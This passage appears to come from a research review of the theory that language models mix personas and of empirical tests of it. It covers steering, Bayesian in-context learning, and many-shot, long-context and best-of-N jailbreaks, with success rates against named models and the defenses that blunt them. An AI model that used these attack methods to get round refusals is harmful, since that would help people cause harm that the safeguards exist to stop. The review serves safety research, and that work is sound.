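Researchers can also add such vectors together. One project in the textbook made ten, one for each end of the five dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and combined them to control several traits at once. A model that is an even mixture of a rude and a polite component writes either a rude sentence or a polite one, while a model halfway along a rudeness direction might write sentences that are all mildly rude.

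The two pictures can still produce similar curves. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats steering as changing a persona's prior odds and examples in the prompt as evidence, so their effects add in log-odds. It applies the same approach to a task with no persona, in which a model has to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial sentences. A good fit to the formula therefore does not prove that a model contains personas. In the persona experiments, the examples and the test questions concerned the same persona, so the results do not show whether a prompt full of examples of one bad trait brings out other bad traits, which Lemma 1 implies would happen in a mixture.

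In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters on a larger scale by having three open models play 275 roles and recording the average internal activity for each. Only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. The direction that accounted for the most variation was almost the same in all three models. It runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, consultants and the model's usual assistant persona.

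In the one model that could be checked both before and after post-training, the main directions were nearly identical. Post-training therefore seems to have placed the assistant within an existing space of characters. The roles spread out along these directions, which fits a continuous range of characters better than it fits two separate groups.

The assistant could also move during a conversation. Another AI model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The assistant stayed near its usual position in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away in those about emotional problems or the nature of AI. This is consistent with the no-drift result, because the user's messages did not come from the assistant's own distribution.

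The way the assistant's position changed between replies is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the assistant's position in its next reply, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. In a mixture, each message adds evidence to the existing log odds, so the latest message should help predict the change in position, while the position itself should depend on the whole conversation.

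These figures fit better with a character that changes to suit the current context. They are not conclusive, because a user's latest message also reflects what came earlier. For example, a message late in a distressing conversation is likely to be distressing too.

Earlier text still had some influence. In another test, the model first answered a harmless question while playing a role and then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the usual assistant, the more often it complied with the request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was only part of the explanation, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

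Lu and colleagues then used a method called activation capping to limit how far the model could move down the assistant axis. When the model's position on the axis falls below a threshold, capping raises it to the threshold, and otherwise it leaves the model's activity unchanged. The correction therefore grows with the strength of the attack, unlike in fixed-strength steering. On prompts that ask for a harmful persona, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on general ability tests. Such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time without capping, so a substantial share still worked with it.

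## Whether language models update as the theorem assumes

Prompting a language model conditions its distribution over texts on the prompt, so its responses follow Bayes' rule for that distribution even if it ignores the prompt. The dispute over whether models are "Bayesian" is about the narrower question of whether their responses to prompts look like inference over a few stable components, with each new piece of evidence shifting the components' weights by about the right amount.

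To test this, researchers choose a set of hypotheses, calculate how an ideal reasoner would update on them, and compare a model's updates with the ideal reasoner's. A model may fail the test because it has no stable components, or because its components differ from the hypotheses the researchers chose.

### A theory of in-context learning

The idea goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), who asked in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* why GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They argued that most documents keep to one pattern, which they called a concept. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the opening sentences, and it can infer a task from a list of examples in the same way.

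In their formal model, the concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. The hidden state changes from token to token, but the concept stays fixed for the whole document, as a component does in BEB.

However, joining separate examples into a prompt produces unusual text. A biography that says "German" rarely continues with "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join may count as evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the model still settles on the right concept, provided that the evidence inside each example exceeds the largest possible loss at the joins. If each token added half a nat of evidence and a join could remove up to three nats, examples of seven tokens would be long enough. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because its prompt is one continuous text from P−, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who strings together unrelated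 bad sentences.

To test the theory, they generated about 1,000 documents from five concepts and trained small networks on them. The networks predicted better when the prompt contained more and longer examples. Networks trained on only one concept or on random transitions gained nothing from examples. Examples also failed to teach a trained network five new concepts, so in this setting a prompt could only select among components the network had learned in training.

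Even though the training text here was an exact mixture, the networks differed in how well they used a prompt. Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 12 and 16 layers predicted ordinary text equally well, but the 16-layer one was more accurate on prompts with examples, at 85 percent against 81. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, so sensitivity to order doesn't rule out a mixture.

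Xie and colleagues assumed perfect training and an unlimited number of examples. Wies and colleagues, whose proof method BEB reuses, dropped both assumptions. They allowed small errors in the model's next-token probabilities and showed that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. But they required every task to have at least some minimum prior probability, and every token to have at least some minimum probability under every task, so that an unnatural join between examples in the prompt could never rule out the correct task.

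Both theories assume that the training text is a mixture and derive what a model trained on it will do. Wolf and colleagues instead assume that the model itself is a mixture, which shortens their proof but leaves more to establish by experiment.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models on exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as flips of a single coin. By de Finetti's theorem, a model treats an infinite series as exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture whose components each draw every observation independently from one fixed distribution. The two-author machine is such a mixture.

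Predictions for exchangeable data must have the martingale property. For any observations Z₁ to Zₙ, any possible value z and any k ≥ 1,

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁…Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁…Zₙ).

The forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for a much later one, averaged over everything the model might write in between. For instance, after two insults, the two-author machine writes an insult next with probability 14.6 percent, and the twentieth sentence after the prompt is also an insult in 14.6 percent of its continuations. The model's own output contains no new information about the coin or the author, so it should not change the forecast on average. This requirement is stronger than the no-drift result for the weight of P−, which holds for every exact mixture.

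Falck and colleagues ran three experiments. The first used coins that land heads 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time, and the second used numbers from a bell curve. The third used short descriptions of patients, whose chance of having a disease was 70 percent with a certain symptom and 30 percent without it. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. Each prompt stated that the observations were independent. The models then continued the series many times, and the researchers checked, among other things, whether the first halves of the continuations differed from the second halves.

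After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they wrote 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often when they wrote 100 instead of 25. With the bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the patient descriptions, both failed.

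Some failures on long series are unsurprising, because a model with a 1 percent chance of a lapse at each flip would have a 63 percent chance of at least one lapse in 100 flips. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations and discarded outliers.

They also measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin shrank as it saw more flips. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than it should have, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the correct rate. The researchers concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

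### What a failure threatens

That conclusion is fair for exchangeable data, but Theorem 1 does not require exchangeability. Suppose the rude author insults the reader in 80 percent of the first hundred sentences and 95 percent of later ones. The machine then fails the martingale test, but the theorem still applies because the rude author never becomes less rude.

A failure would matter more if the model had no persistent component, as in the earlier example of a character that can switch. In that example, the first sentence after a bad one is bad 95 percent of the time, the tenth 60 percent of the time and the fiftieth 9 percent of the time, so the model fails the martingale test. The test cannot show whether a model that fails it has a persistent component, so a failure is a reason to doubt persistence but does not refute it.

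If language models do not update as the theorem assumes, that is a bigger problem for calculations that treat examples as interchangeable. Wei and colleagues, for example, assumed that an answer depends only on the current request once the component is fixed. If that assumption is wrong, multiplying the evidence in one example by the number of examples can give the wrong prompt length.

Passing the test wouldn't vindicate the theorem either. Treutlein's model that ignores its prompt has the martingale property exactly.

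### Forgetting old coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. All the models they tested favored heads before seeing any flips. Describing the coin's bias in words barely affected models without instruction tuning, which usually kept giving heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent. Actual flips had more effect. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, but even after a hundred, its predictions did not fully match the coin's bias.

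To follow the updates step by step, they used series of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75 percent for the first half and 25 percent for the second. Ordinary Bayesian counting of heads and tails matched the general shape of the models' predictions but reacted to the change more slowly than the models did. Shrinking the old counts by a constant factor before each new flip improved the fit, in some cases making it nearly perfect.

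A factor of 1 would mean no forgetting. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. At 0.47, all the past flips together carry less weight than two undiscounted flips. Gupta and colleagues write that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster. This was true of two of the three pairs they fitted, but for Mistral 7B the factor was higher in the instruction-tuned version, at 0.91 compared with 0.69.

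They attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. However, such rapid forgetting is itself faulty updating if the coin never changes. It makes more sense if the coin might change, as this one did, so the models behaved more like a reasoner tracking a state that can switch than one identifying a permanent component.

Forgetting could protect a model from an attacker if the evidence faded but the prior did not. That was the case in the earlier example of discounted evidence, where the prompt could never overcome a large enough deficit. In the formula that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the prior fades too. Suppose a model starts with a belief equivalent to 1 head and 999 tails and then sees ten heads in a row. Without forgetting, it gives heads a probability of about 1 percent. With a factor of 0.47, the probability is about 80 percent. If a model's safety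 training faded in this way, a short run of bad examples would overwhelm it.

### Inferring a type without using it

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found that models agreed with Bayes' rule much less reliably. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models saw 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. Smaller models tended to stay too close to even odds, while larger ones often became too certain. The smaller models could also respond quite differently when the same flips arrived in a single prompt.

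Exact inference over a few components can look like overconfidence, so going too far doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks components. Samanta and colleagues compared the models with a reasoner that starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. A mixture could instead contain just three coins, which land heads 10, 50 and 90 percent of the time and start with equal weights. If 100 flips give 75 heads, that result is 47 times as likely with the 90 percent coin as with the fair one. The mixture then predicts heads with a probability of 89 percent, while Samanta and colleagues' reasoner gives 75 percent.

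Their second experiment is closer to the theorem because it has a small number of fixed components and an exact posterior. A model received descriptions of four types of film viewer, then 50 ratings by one viewer with the titles hidden. It had to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. The table gives the average distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

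| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were generally better at identifying the type, but their rating predictions were further from the correct probabilities. The last two models and Qwen 14B could not be mixtures with the correct ratings for each type. Such a mixture averages its predictions over the types, and averaging cannot increase an error in the weights, so the second distance (for ratings) could never exceed the first (for types).

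This may be partly because the models were given only each type's average ratings, while the reference used the full distributions. Some predictions improved when a model was told which type it had judged most likely, but the gains were small and uneven.

In the proof of Theorem 1, a single weight w applies to everything the prompted model writes. These results suggest that asking a model which type of person it is dealing with may not reveal the weights it uses in its other answers. Such weights may still exist, since the two questions are different prompts.

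### Adding up log odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (first posted in November 2025, revised in March 2026) reports the closest match to the theorem's arithmetic. Its five main personas represent psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and would answer "yes" to exactly half, so a model cannot match it by always answering "yes".

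The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts containing up to 128 of these questions with the persona's answers, and they also steered the model at one layer.

Adding a term for steering to the earlier formula for the log odds of the persona gives

b + kr + cN^(1−η).

Here r is the strength of steering and k is its effect per unit, in nats. As before, b is the log prior odds and cN^(1−η) is the evidence from N examples. The researchers let the evidence from each added example fade as a power of N because earlier work, including the first study of many-shot jailbreaking, had found this pattern.

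The nth example then adds about c(1−η)/n^η nats of evidence. This decays at the same rate as in the relaxed condition of Wolf and colleagues, so the total evidence still grows without limit, but more slowly than the main theorem assumes.

The persona becomes more likely than not once the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(b + kr)/c]^(1/(1−η)).

Suppose the log odds start at −8 and c = 1. With constant evidence, the crossover comes after 8 examples. With η = 0.5, the total evidence is √N, so the crossover comes after 64 examples.

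| Effect of steering | Examples needed with constant evidence | Examples needed with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nats toward the persona | 4 | 16 |
| None | 8 | 64 |
| 4 nats away from the persona | 12 | 144 |

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted the crossover points well, with a correlation between predicted and observed points of 0.97 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

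Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it acts as a change of prior. In BEB's terms, it changes α but not β. A fixed amount of steering away from a bad persona therefore only delays an attacker, but the delay is much longer if evidence fades. In the table, with four nats of steering, the attacker needs four more examples when evidence is constant and 80 more when η = 0.5.

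This holds only for moderate steering. At large strengths, the probabilities moved toward 50 percent even after many examples, and one small model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. The fit therefore shows that the effects of steering and examples add up within a certain range, but not that steering acts on a stored prior inside the model.

The researchers fitted the formula's four adjustable numbers separately for each model and persona, using averages over 100 random prompts. They note that the formula describes these averages better than individual responses. The average would rise gradually even if every prompt switched the model abruptly and completely from one character to the other, as long as the switches happened at different prompt lengths. An attacker uses one particular prompt, and its crossover could be far from the predicted length.

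The choice of personas also favored the theory. The researchers picked ones they expected a model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the results cannot show that every bad behavior has a crossover. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas and interests the models already tended to show.

Most of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although the formula did equally well on Llama 3.1 70B. The more serious limitation is that saying "yes" to a statement about one's personality takes a single token, whereas complying with a harmful request takes a long answer, which a model can begin and then abandon. Arora and colleagues fitted a similar Bayesian formula to harmful compliance, and their fits were worst there.

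## Many-shot jailbreaking

A many-shot jailbreak looks a lot like the prompt in Theorem 1. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. If each example is evidence for an ill-behaved component, enough examples should overcome its prior weight α, however small.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how the attack's success grows with the number of examples. Others had already tried the attack with a few examples. Longer versions became practical when context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more a year later. Anthropic published its own summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, on 2 April 2024, after privately warning other developers.

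Anil and colleagues cite BEB as showing that, if language models do Bayesian inference over their context, a long enough prompt can elicit any behavior they are capable of. This summary leaves out the persistent component, which the theorem also requires.

### How success grew with length

The researchers generated the examples with a model that had learned to follow instructions but had not learned to refuse. They shuffled hundreds of question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation and sent it as one message. This method requires direct access to the model, because chat websites do not let users insert an invented conversation history.

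The main target was Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time. The table gives the share of harmful answers to four kinds of request.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate had not leveled off. Insults were easier to elicit. After about eight examples of an assistant insulting its user, Claude 2.0 answered more than half of a set of innocent questions with insults. After 256 examples, it insulted the user in more than 90 percent of its answers. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the psychopathic answer almost every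 time after about 128 examples.

A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code, using the HarmBench benchmark. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 31 percent of the time against Claude 2.0, compared with 2 percent for the best earlier attack.

Examples of discriminatory answers alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with deceptive requests, but combining examples from every category except deception worked about as well as using examples of deception. A mixture of authors could produce this result, because discriminatory answers fit an author who is merely prejudiced, while compliance with many kinds of request suggests one who will comply with anything.

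### The power law

Success rates reveal little while they are near zero, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers, which is minus the log of the probability the model gives to a particular answer. A lower NLL means a likelier answer. Averaged over many requests, it followed

NLL = C·n^(−p) + K,

where n is the number of examples, K is the level the curve approaches, C sets its height and p sets how fast it falls. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Anil and colleagues call the height of that line its intercept and p its slope.

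The same formula described how the base model behind Claude 2.0 learned six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions, from examples. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and so needed fewer examples, but this may not be a general rule. In an older family, the researchers could fit results on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and on school mathematics with an exponent that did not depend on model size.

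### What training and warnings changed

Ordinary post-training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but did not lower the slope. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt had no examples, but each added example still made them more likely. Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability, which would change every NLL. The researchers adjusted for this by varying the sampling temperature and found that it explained only a small part of the intercept's rise.

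They then trained models on the attack itself. The training prompts contained up to ten examples followed by a good answer, and the test prompts contained up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, and the slope hardly changed. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Putting 20 refused requests at the start of a prompt with 205 harmful examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 61 to 54 percent, while a written warning before and after the user's text lowered it to 2 percent. If a refusal and a harmful example carry similar amounts of evidence, 20 refusals should have little effect against 205 harmful examples. The warning's effect is harder to explain this way, because a few sentences undid most of the effect of 205 examples. If the model were an exact mixture, the warning would have to be very strong evidence for P+. Anthropic reported that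 it had deployed some mitigations but did not say which.

### The curve a simple mixture would produce

Longer prompts worked better, and none of the training removed the effect; it mainly raised the intercept. These results fit the theorem, though the curve's shape differs from what the theorem's simplest case predicts.

Take a mixture of two components in which each example carries exactly β nats and P+ practically never gives the harmful answer. By equation 10, after n examples the NLL lies above its final level K by

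log(1 + e^(log 1/α − βn)).

This gap falls linearly until the evidence cancels the initial deficit. After that it shrinks exponentially, by a factor of e^β with every example. A power law shrinks much more slowly, by a constant factor each time the number of examples doubles.

The table compares them for log 1/α = 10. In the third column, β is spread evenly from 0 to 1 nat across requests, with the same average as in the second column.

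| Examples | Gap with β = 0.5 for every request | Average gap with β from 0 to 1 | Power law, 9.5/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 0.002 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 256 | 6 × 10⁻⁵² | 0.20 | 0.59 |

If β is the same for every request, the attack is essentially complete after 32 examples, and 200 more would have no measurable effect. Claude 2.0's behavior, however, was still changing after 128 examples.

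The success rates on deceptive requests also suggest that each added example has less effect as the prompt grows. The log-odds of a harmful answer rose by about 0.21 nats per example between 8 and 16 examples, but by 0.012 nats per example between 128 and 205. If each example had kept adding 0.21 nats, harmful answers would have been practically certain long before the 205th.

### Mixtures that produce power laws

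The third column shows one way to reconcile the mixture with a power law. From 32 examples on, the average gap halves each time the number of examples doubles, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. After n examples, the requests the model still resists are mostly those with β below 10/n, and doubling n halves their share. The gap for each request shrinks exponentially at its own rate, and only the average follows a power law. A different spread of β gives a different exponent.

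This explanation suits the data because the published NLL is an average over many requests. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues report that C(1 + n/m)^(−p) + K, where m is another fitted constant, fits some of their curves better, particularly for small n. Averaging e^(−βn) over a gamma distribution of β, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, gives exactly (1 + n/m)^(−p). *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a theory of repeated jailbreak attempts, calls it well established that averages over unequal success rates produce power laws. Testing the explanation here would require plotting the curve for each request separately.

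If every request had a β of at least some positive minimum, the average would eventually fall exponentially too. The published curves, which extend to a few hundred examples, show no shift to an exponential fall.

Many ill-behaved components in one mixture do not slow the attack in the same way, because the prompt shifts weight toward whichever component fits it best. They can still produce a power law if they differ by degrees. Suppose a model contains assistants that comply with harmful requests at every rate from 0 to 100 percent, all equally common. After n compliant answers in a row, the probability of another is (n+1)/(n+2), which is about 1/n short of 1.

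Theorem 1 applies to this model. The assistants that comply more than 90 percent of the time have a combined weight of 0.1 and stay ill-behaved after every prompt, so they can serve as P−. Getting closer to complete compliance requires a narrower group, which has less weight and is harder to distinguish from the rest. A power law is therefore compatible with the theorem, but not with one fixed pair of components and constant evidence.

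Evidence that weakens with each example can also produce a power law. If the nth example carries β/n nats (the case η = 1), the gap shrinks as n^(−β) once the deficit is overcome. For any smaller η, the gap eventually falls faster than every power law. On this reading the slope is β, so training that doesn't change the slope has not raised β, contrary to Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that RLHF raises it.

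In an appendix, Anil and colleagues offer a model that produces a power law with an exponent of 1 from averaging alone, without a mixture. An attention head, one part of the network, gives equal attention to every example and averages the information from them. The average of n random examples typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Positive and negative differences cancel to a first approximation, which leaves an average effect on the success rate proportional to 1/n. Attention to the marker at the start of the text can add another term proportional to 1/n, because the marker's share of the attention shrinks as examples accumulate.

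Chen and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which the examples act somewhat like training steps that adapt the model as it processes the prompt. Since many mechanisms lead to similar curves, the power law is weak evidence for any one of them.

### What the intercept can tell us

In a mixture, lowering α raises the intercept. With one β for every request, the gap at large n is e^(−βn)/α, so making P− a thousand times rarer multiplies the gap by a thousand at every such n. On logarithmic axes, the curve moves up without changing its slope at any given n. In the third column of the table, raising log 1/α from 10 to 20 multiplies the later gaps by about four and leaves the exponent unchanged.

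The number of examples the attacker needs differs greatly, though. With β fixed at 0.5, raising log 1/α from 10 to 20 requires 20 more examples. When β varies between requests, reaching the same average gap takes four times as many examples. A power law is therefore better for the defender than the exponential curve if the context window is limited.

Factors other than α can also raise the intercept, however. A long answer has a high NLL even when the model is likely to comply, because there are many ways to word it. The deceptive answers in one of the training experiments had NLLs above 500 nats. If examples teach the model the length and style of the answers, the NLL will fall even if the model is no more likely to comply. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) reports this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily while the success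 rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Both measures changed for Claude 2.0, so its results are more convincing.

### Do long prompts weaken refusals whatever they contain?

Kim and colleagues argue that the length of the prompt matters more than the examples. They tested open Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of text, followed by one of 50 requests that the models normally refuse. Most of the prompts also began with a jailbreak instruction, so those tests measure how much long text adds to another attack. The table gives the success rate for Qwen 2.5 7B when the prompt includes such an instruction.

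| Examples | All harmful | Half harmful | All harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| 16 | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| 64 | 4% | 46% | 2% |
| 128 | 4% | 0% | 12% |
| 256 | 7% | 12% | 19% |
| 512 | 87% | 50% | 71% |

In full-length prompts, ordinary questions with ordinary answers worked nearly as well as harmful ones, although in a mixture, harmless answers should be neutral or favor P+. Steadily accumulating evidence also can't explain a success rate that rises to 46 percent and then drops to zero. Llama 3.1 70B's rate was just as erratic, at 49 percent after two harmful examples, zero after 16 and 85 percent after 512.

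The number of examples predicted success poorly. With 128 harmful examples, the attack on Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded 92 percent of the time when each example had about 1,000 tokens, 4 percent when each had about 250, and 2 percent when each had about 64. This alone does not contradict the theorem, since a longer example can carry more evidence.

Meaningless text is a bigger problem for the Behavior Expectation Bounds explanation. On the Llama models, scrambled Latin filler and a single example repeated hundreds of times each worked at least as well as varied harmful examples. Essays by the investor Paul Graham were particularly effective on the Llama 3.1 models and Qwen 2.5 72B. Scrambled Latin provides no evidence about whether an assistant is malicious, and a repeated example provides little after the first few copies because any component would predict that the repetition will continue.

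Other studies found that length alone can matter. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded harmful tasks for AI agents with random tokens, unrelated books or related articles, leaving out related text that might itself prompt a refusal. It described the agents' safety mechanisms as unstable. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that a protective system prompt worked well in short contexts, but in long ones the model resisted jailbreaks less well with the prompt than with no system prompt. The fading of old evidence would not by itself explain this, because it would make the system prompt useless rather than harmful. Methods that changed the model's internal activity at every token remained effective in long contexts.

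But length is not the whole explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Kim and colleagues tested with its safety filters off, became safer with long filler. Attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time with no essays, 49 percent with a small amount of essay text and 0.6 percent with the most they tried. With harmful examples instead, attacks still succeeded 31 percent of the time at full length. Kim and colleagues present these results as confirming their pattern, but the results look more like a counterexample.

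The insults that Anil and colleagues elicited are also hard to explain by prompt length. If a long prompt only weakened refusals, the model would still answer a question about Cantonese opera politely, because the question contains nothing to refuse. Claude 2.0 answered such questions with insults because the examples in the prompt contained insulting answers. Discriminatory examples also failed to elicit deceptive answers, which is another sign that the content of the examples matters.

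Training seems to affect which explanation holds. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B complied more after harmful examples but not after harmless ones, as the theorem's account would suggest. After tuning, harmful examples increased compliance less than before, while harmless ones increased it more. Perhaps post-training taught the model to recognize the usual attack without making its refusals reliable in long prompts. A jailbreak that succeeds near the limit of a context window is therefore poor evidence for a mixture unless harmless text of the same length fails to produce the same behavior.

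### Later models and reasoning

According to Kim and colleagues, Meta reported that supervised training had made Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot attacks. Their own tests, which used an ordinary instruction instead of the jailbreak, partly support this.

| Model | 256 harmful examples | 512 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 78% |
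| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.5% | 4% |

The largest Llama model was the most vulnerable in its family, as Anil and colleagues would have predicted, but the largest Qwen model was the least vulnerable in its family.

Later commercial models were harder to break with examples alone. The 32-example attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one time in ten. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reason in writing before they answer, varying both the length of the attack and the amount of reasoning. Many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on one set of misuse requests and up to 25 percent on another. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

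Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning tests the theorem more sharply than a success rate does. In an exact mixture, the model's own text leaves the weight of P− unchanged on average, and a persistent P− stays ill-behaved after any amount of reasoning, so reasoning could help only by making P+ more careful. Suppose an attack has given P− nearly all the weight, so that the model almost always complies when it answers immediately. If the same model usually refuses after reasoning, it does not have the persistent component that the attack was supposed to select. The low rates for o1 do not settle this, because the o1 models were also trained differently.

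### When the curve goes flat

Anil and colleagues never removed the slope, but Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) often did in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 texts, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a good answer. Half of the attacks used invented speaker labels in place of the model's real turn markers.

Before this training, 48 examples of insults made the model respond inappropriately 96 or 97 percent of the time, depending on which AI model judged the answers. Afterwards, the rate was at most 3 percent. On three sets of harmful requests, the rate fell from 21–46 percent to 1–4 percent. The slope for insults disappeared, and for two of the three harmful sets it changed sign, so more examples made harmful answers slightly less likely. The model could still learn a new task from examples, and its score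 on a conversation test did not change significantly.

Removing the real turn markers from the user's text, without any fine-tuning, also stopped nearly all the harmful answers, though not the insults. This may explain why Kim and colleagues, who labeled the speakers in plain text, found that harmful examples never succeeded on the same model under an ordinary instruction. The prompts Wolf and colleagues used to misalign Llama 2 did have real turn markers. Changing the labels did not protect Claude 2.0, however, and if anything made the attack more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their smaller model had trouble following invented labels.

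Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the invented labels in their training data. The number of examples may also matter. They trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and tested with up to 48, while Anil and colleagues tested with three times as many examples as they had trained on. One harmful set still kept a downward slope. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, would jailbreak the fine-tuned model on that set. They thought this exceeded the model's context window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model with a window of 128,000, so the prediction can be tested.

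In the theorem's terms, a flat curve could mean that training taught the model to disregard the examples, so they no longer carry evidence. It could also mean that training made the bad component recover when a new request arrives, so that component is not persistent. A falling curve, where harmful answers become less likely as examples are added, suggests that the model has learned to recognize the attack and respond more cautiously. If the examples were sampled from P−, each one would increase its weight, so harmful answers could become less likely only if P+ or P− itself behaved better as the attack went on.

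A curve can also be flat because the tests stopped too early. Suppose α is 10⁻¹², each example carries 0.25 nats, and P+ gives the harmful answer one time in a million. At first P− has so little weight that nearly all the probability of a harmful answer comes from P+. The curve therefore looks flat for about 50 examples, and a test that stopped at 48 would miss the later rise. P− outweighs P+ after about 110 examples.

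Even if the attack curve stayed flat at every length, it would cover only one kind of prompt. The theorem defines β by the text P− would generate, which may not resemble a list of answered requests. Fine-tuning that stops many-shot jailbreaking may leave a model open to an attack that builds gradually over a conversation, or to bad examples in a form absent from its training. No finite set of attack curves can rule out the theorem's premise, because a defender would have to show that no component stays ill-behaved after every prompt.

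## Best-of-N jailbreaking and repeated sampling

Best-of-N jailbreaking sends many short prompts, each a random variation of the same harmful request, and stops at the first harmful answer. Unlike a many-shot attack, which puts all its text into one prompt, it sends each request separately, so later prompts don't include earlier refused requests. Best-of-n reranking has a similar name but is a defense.

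### Ten thousand variations of a request

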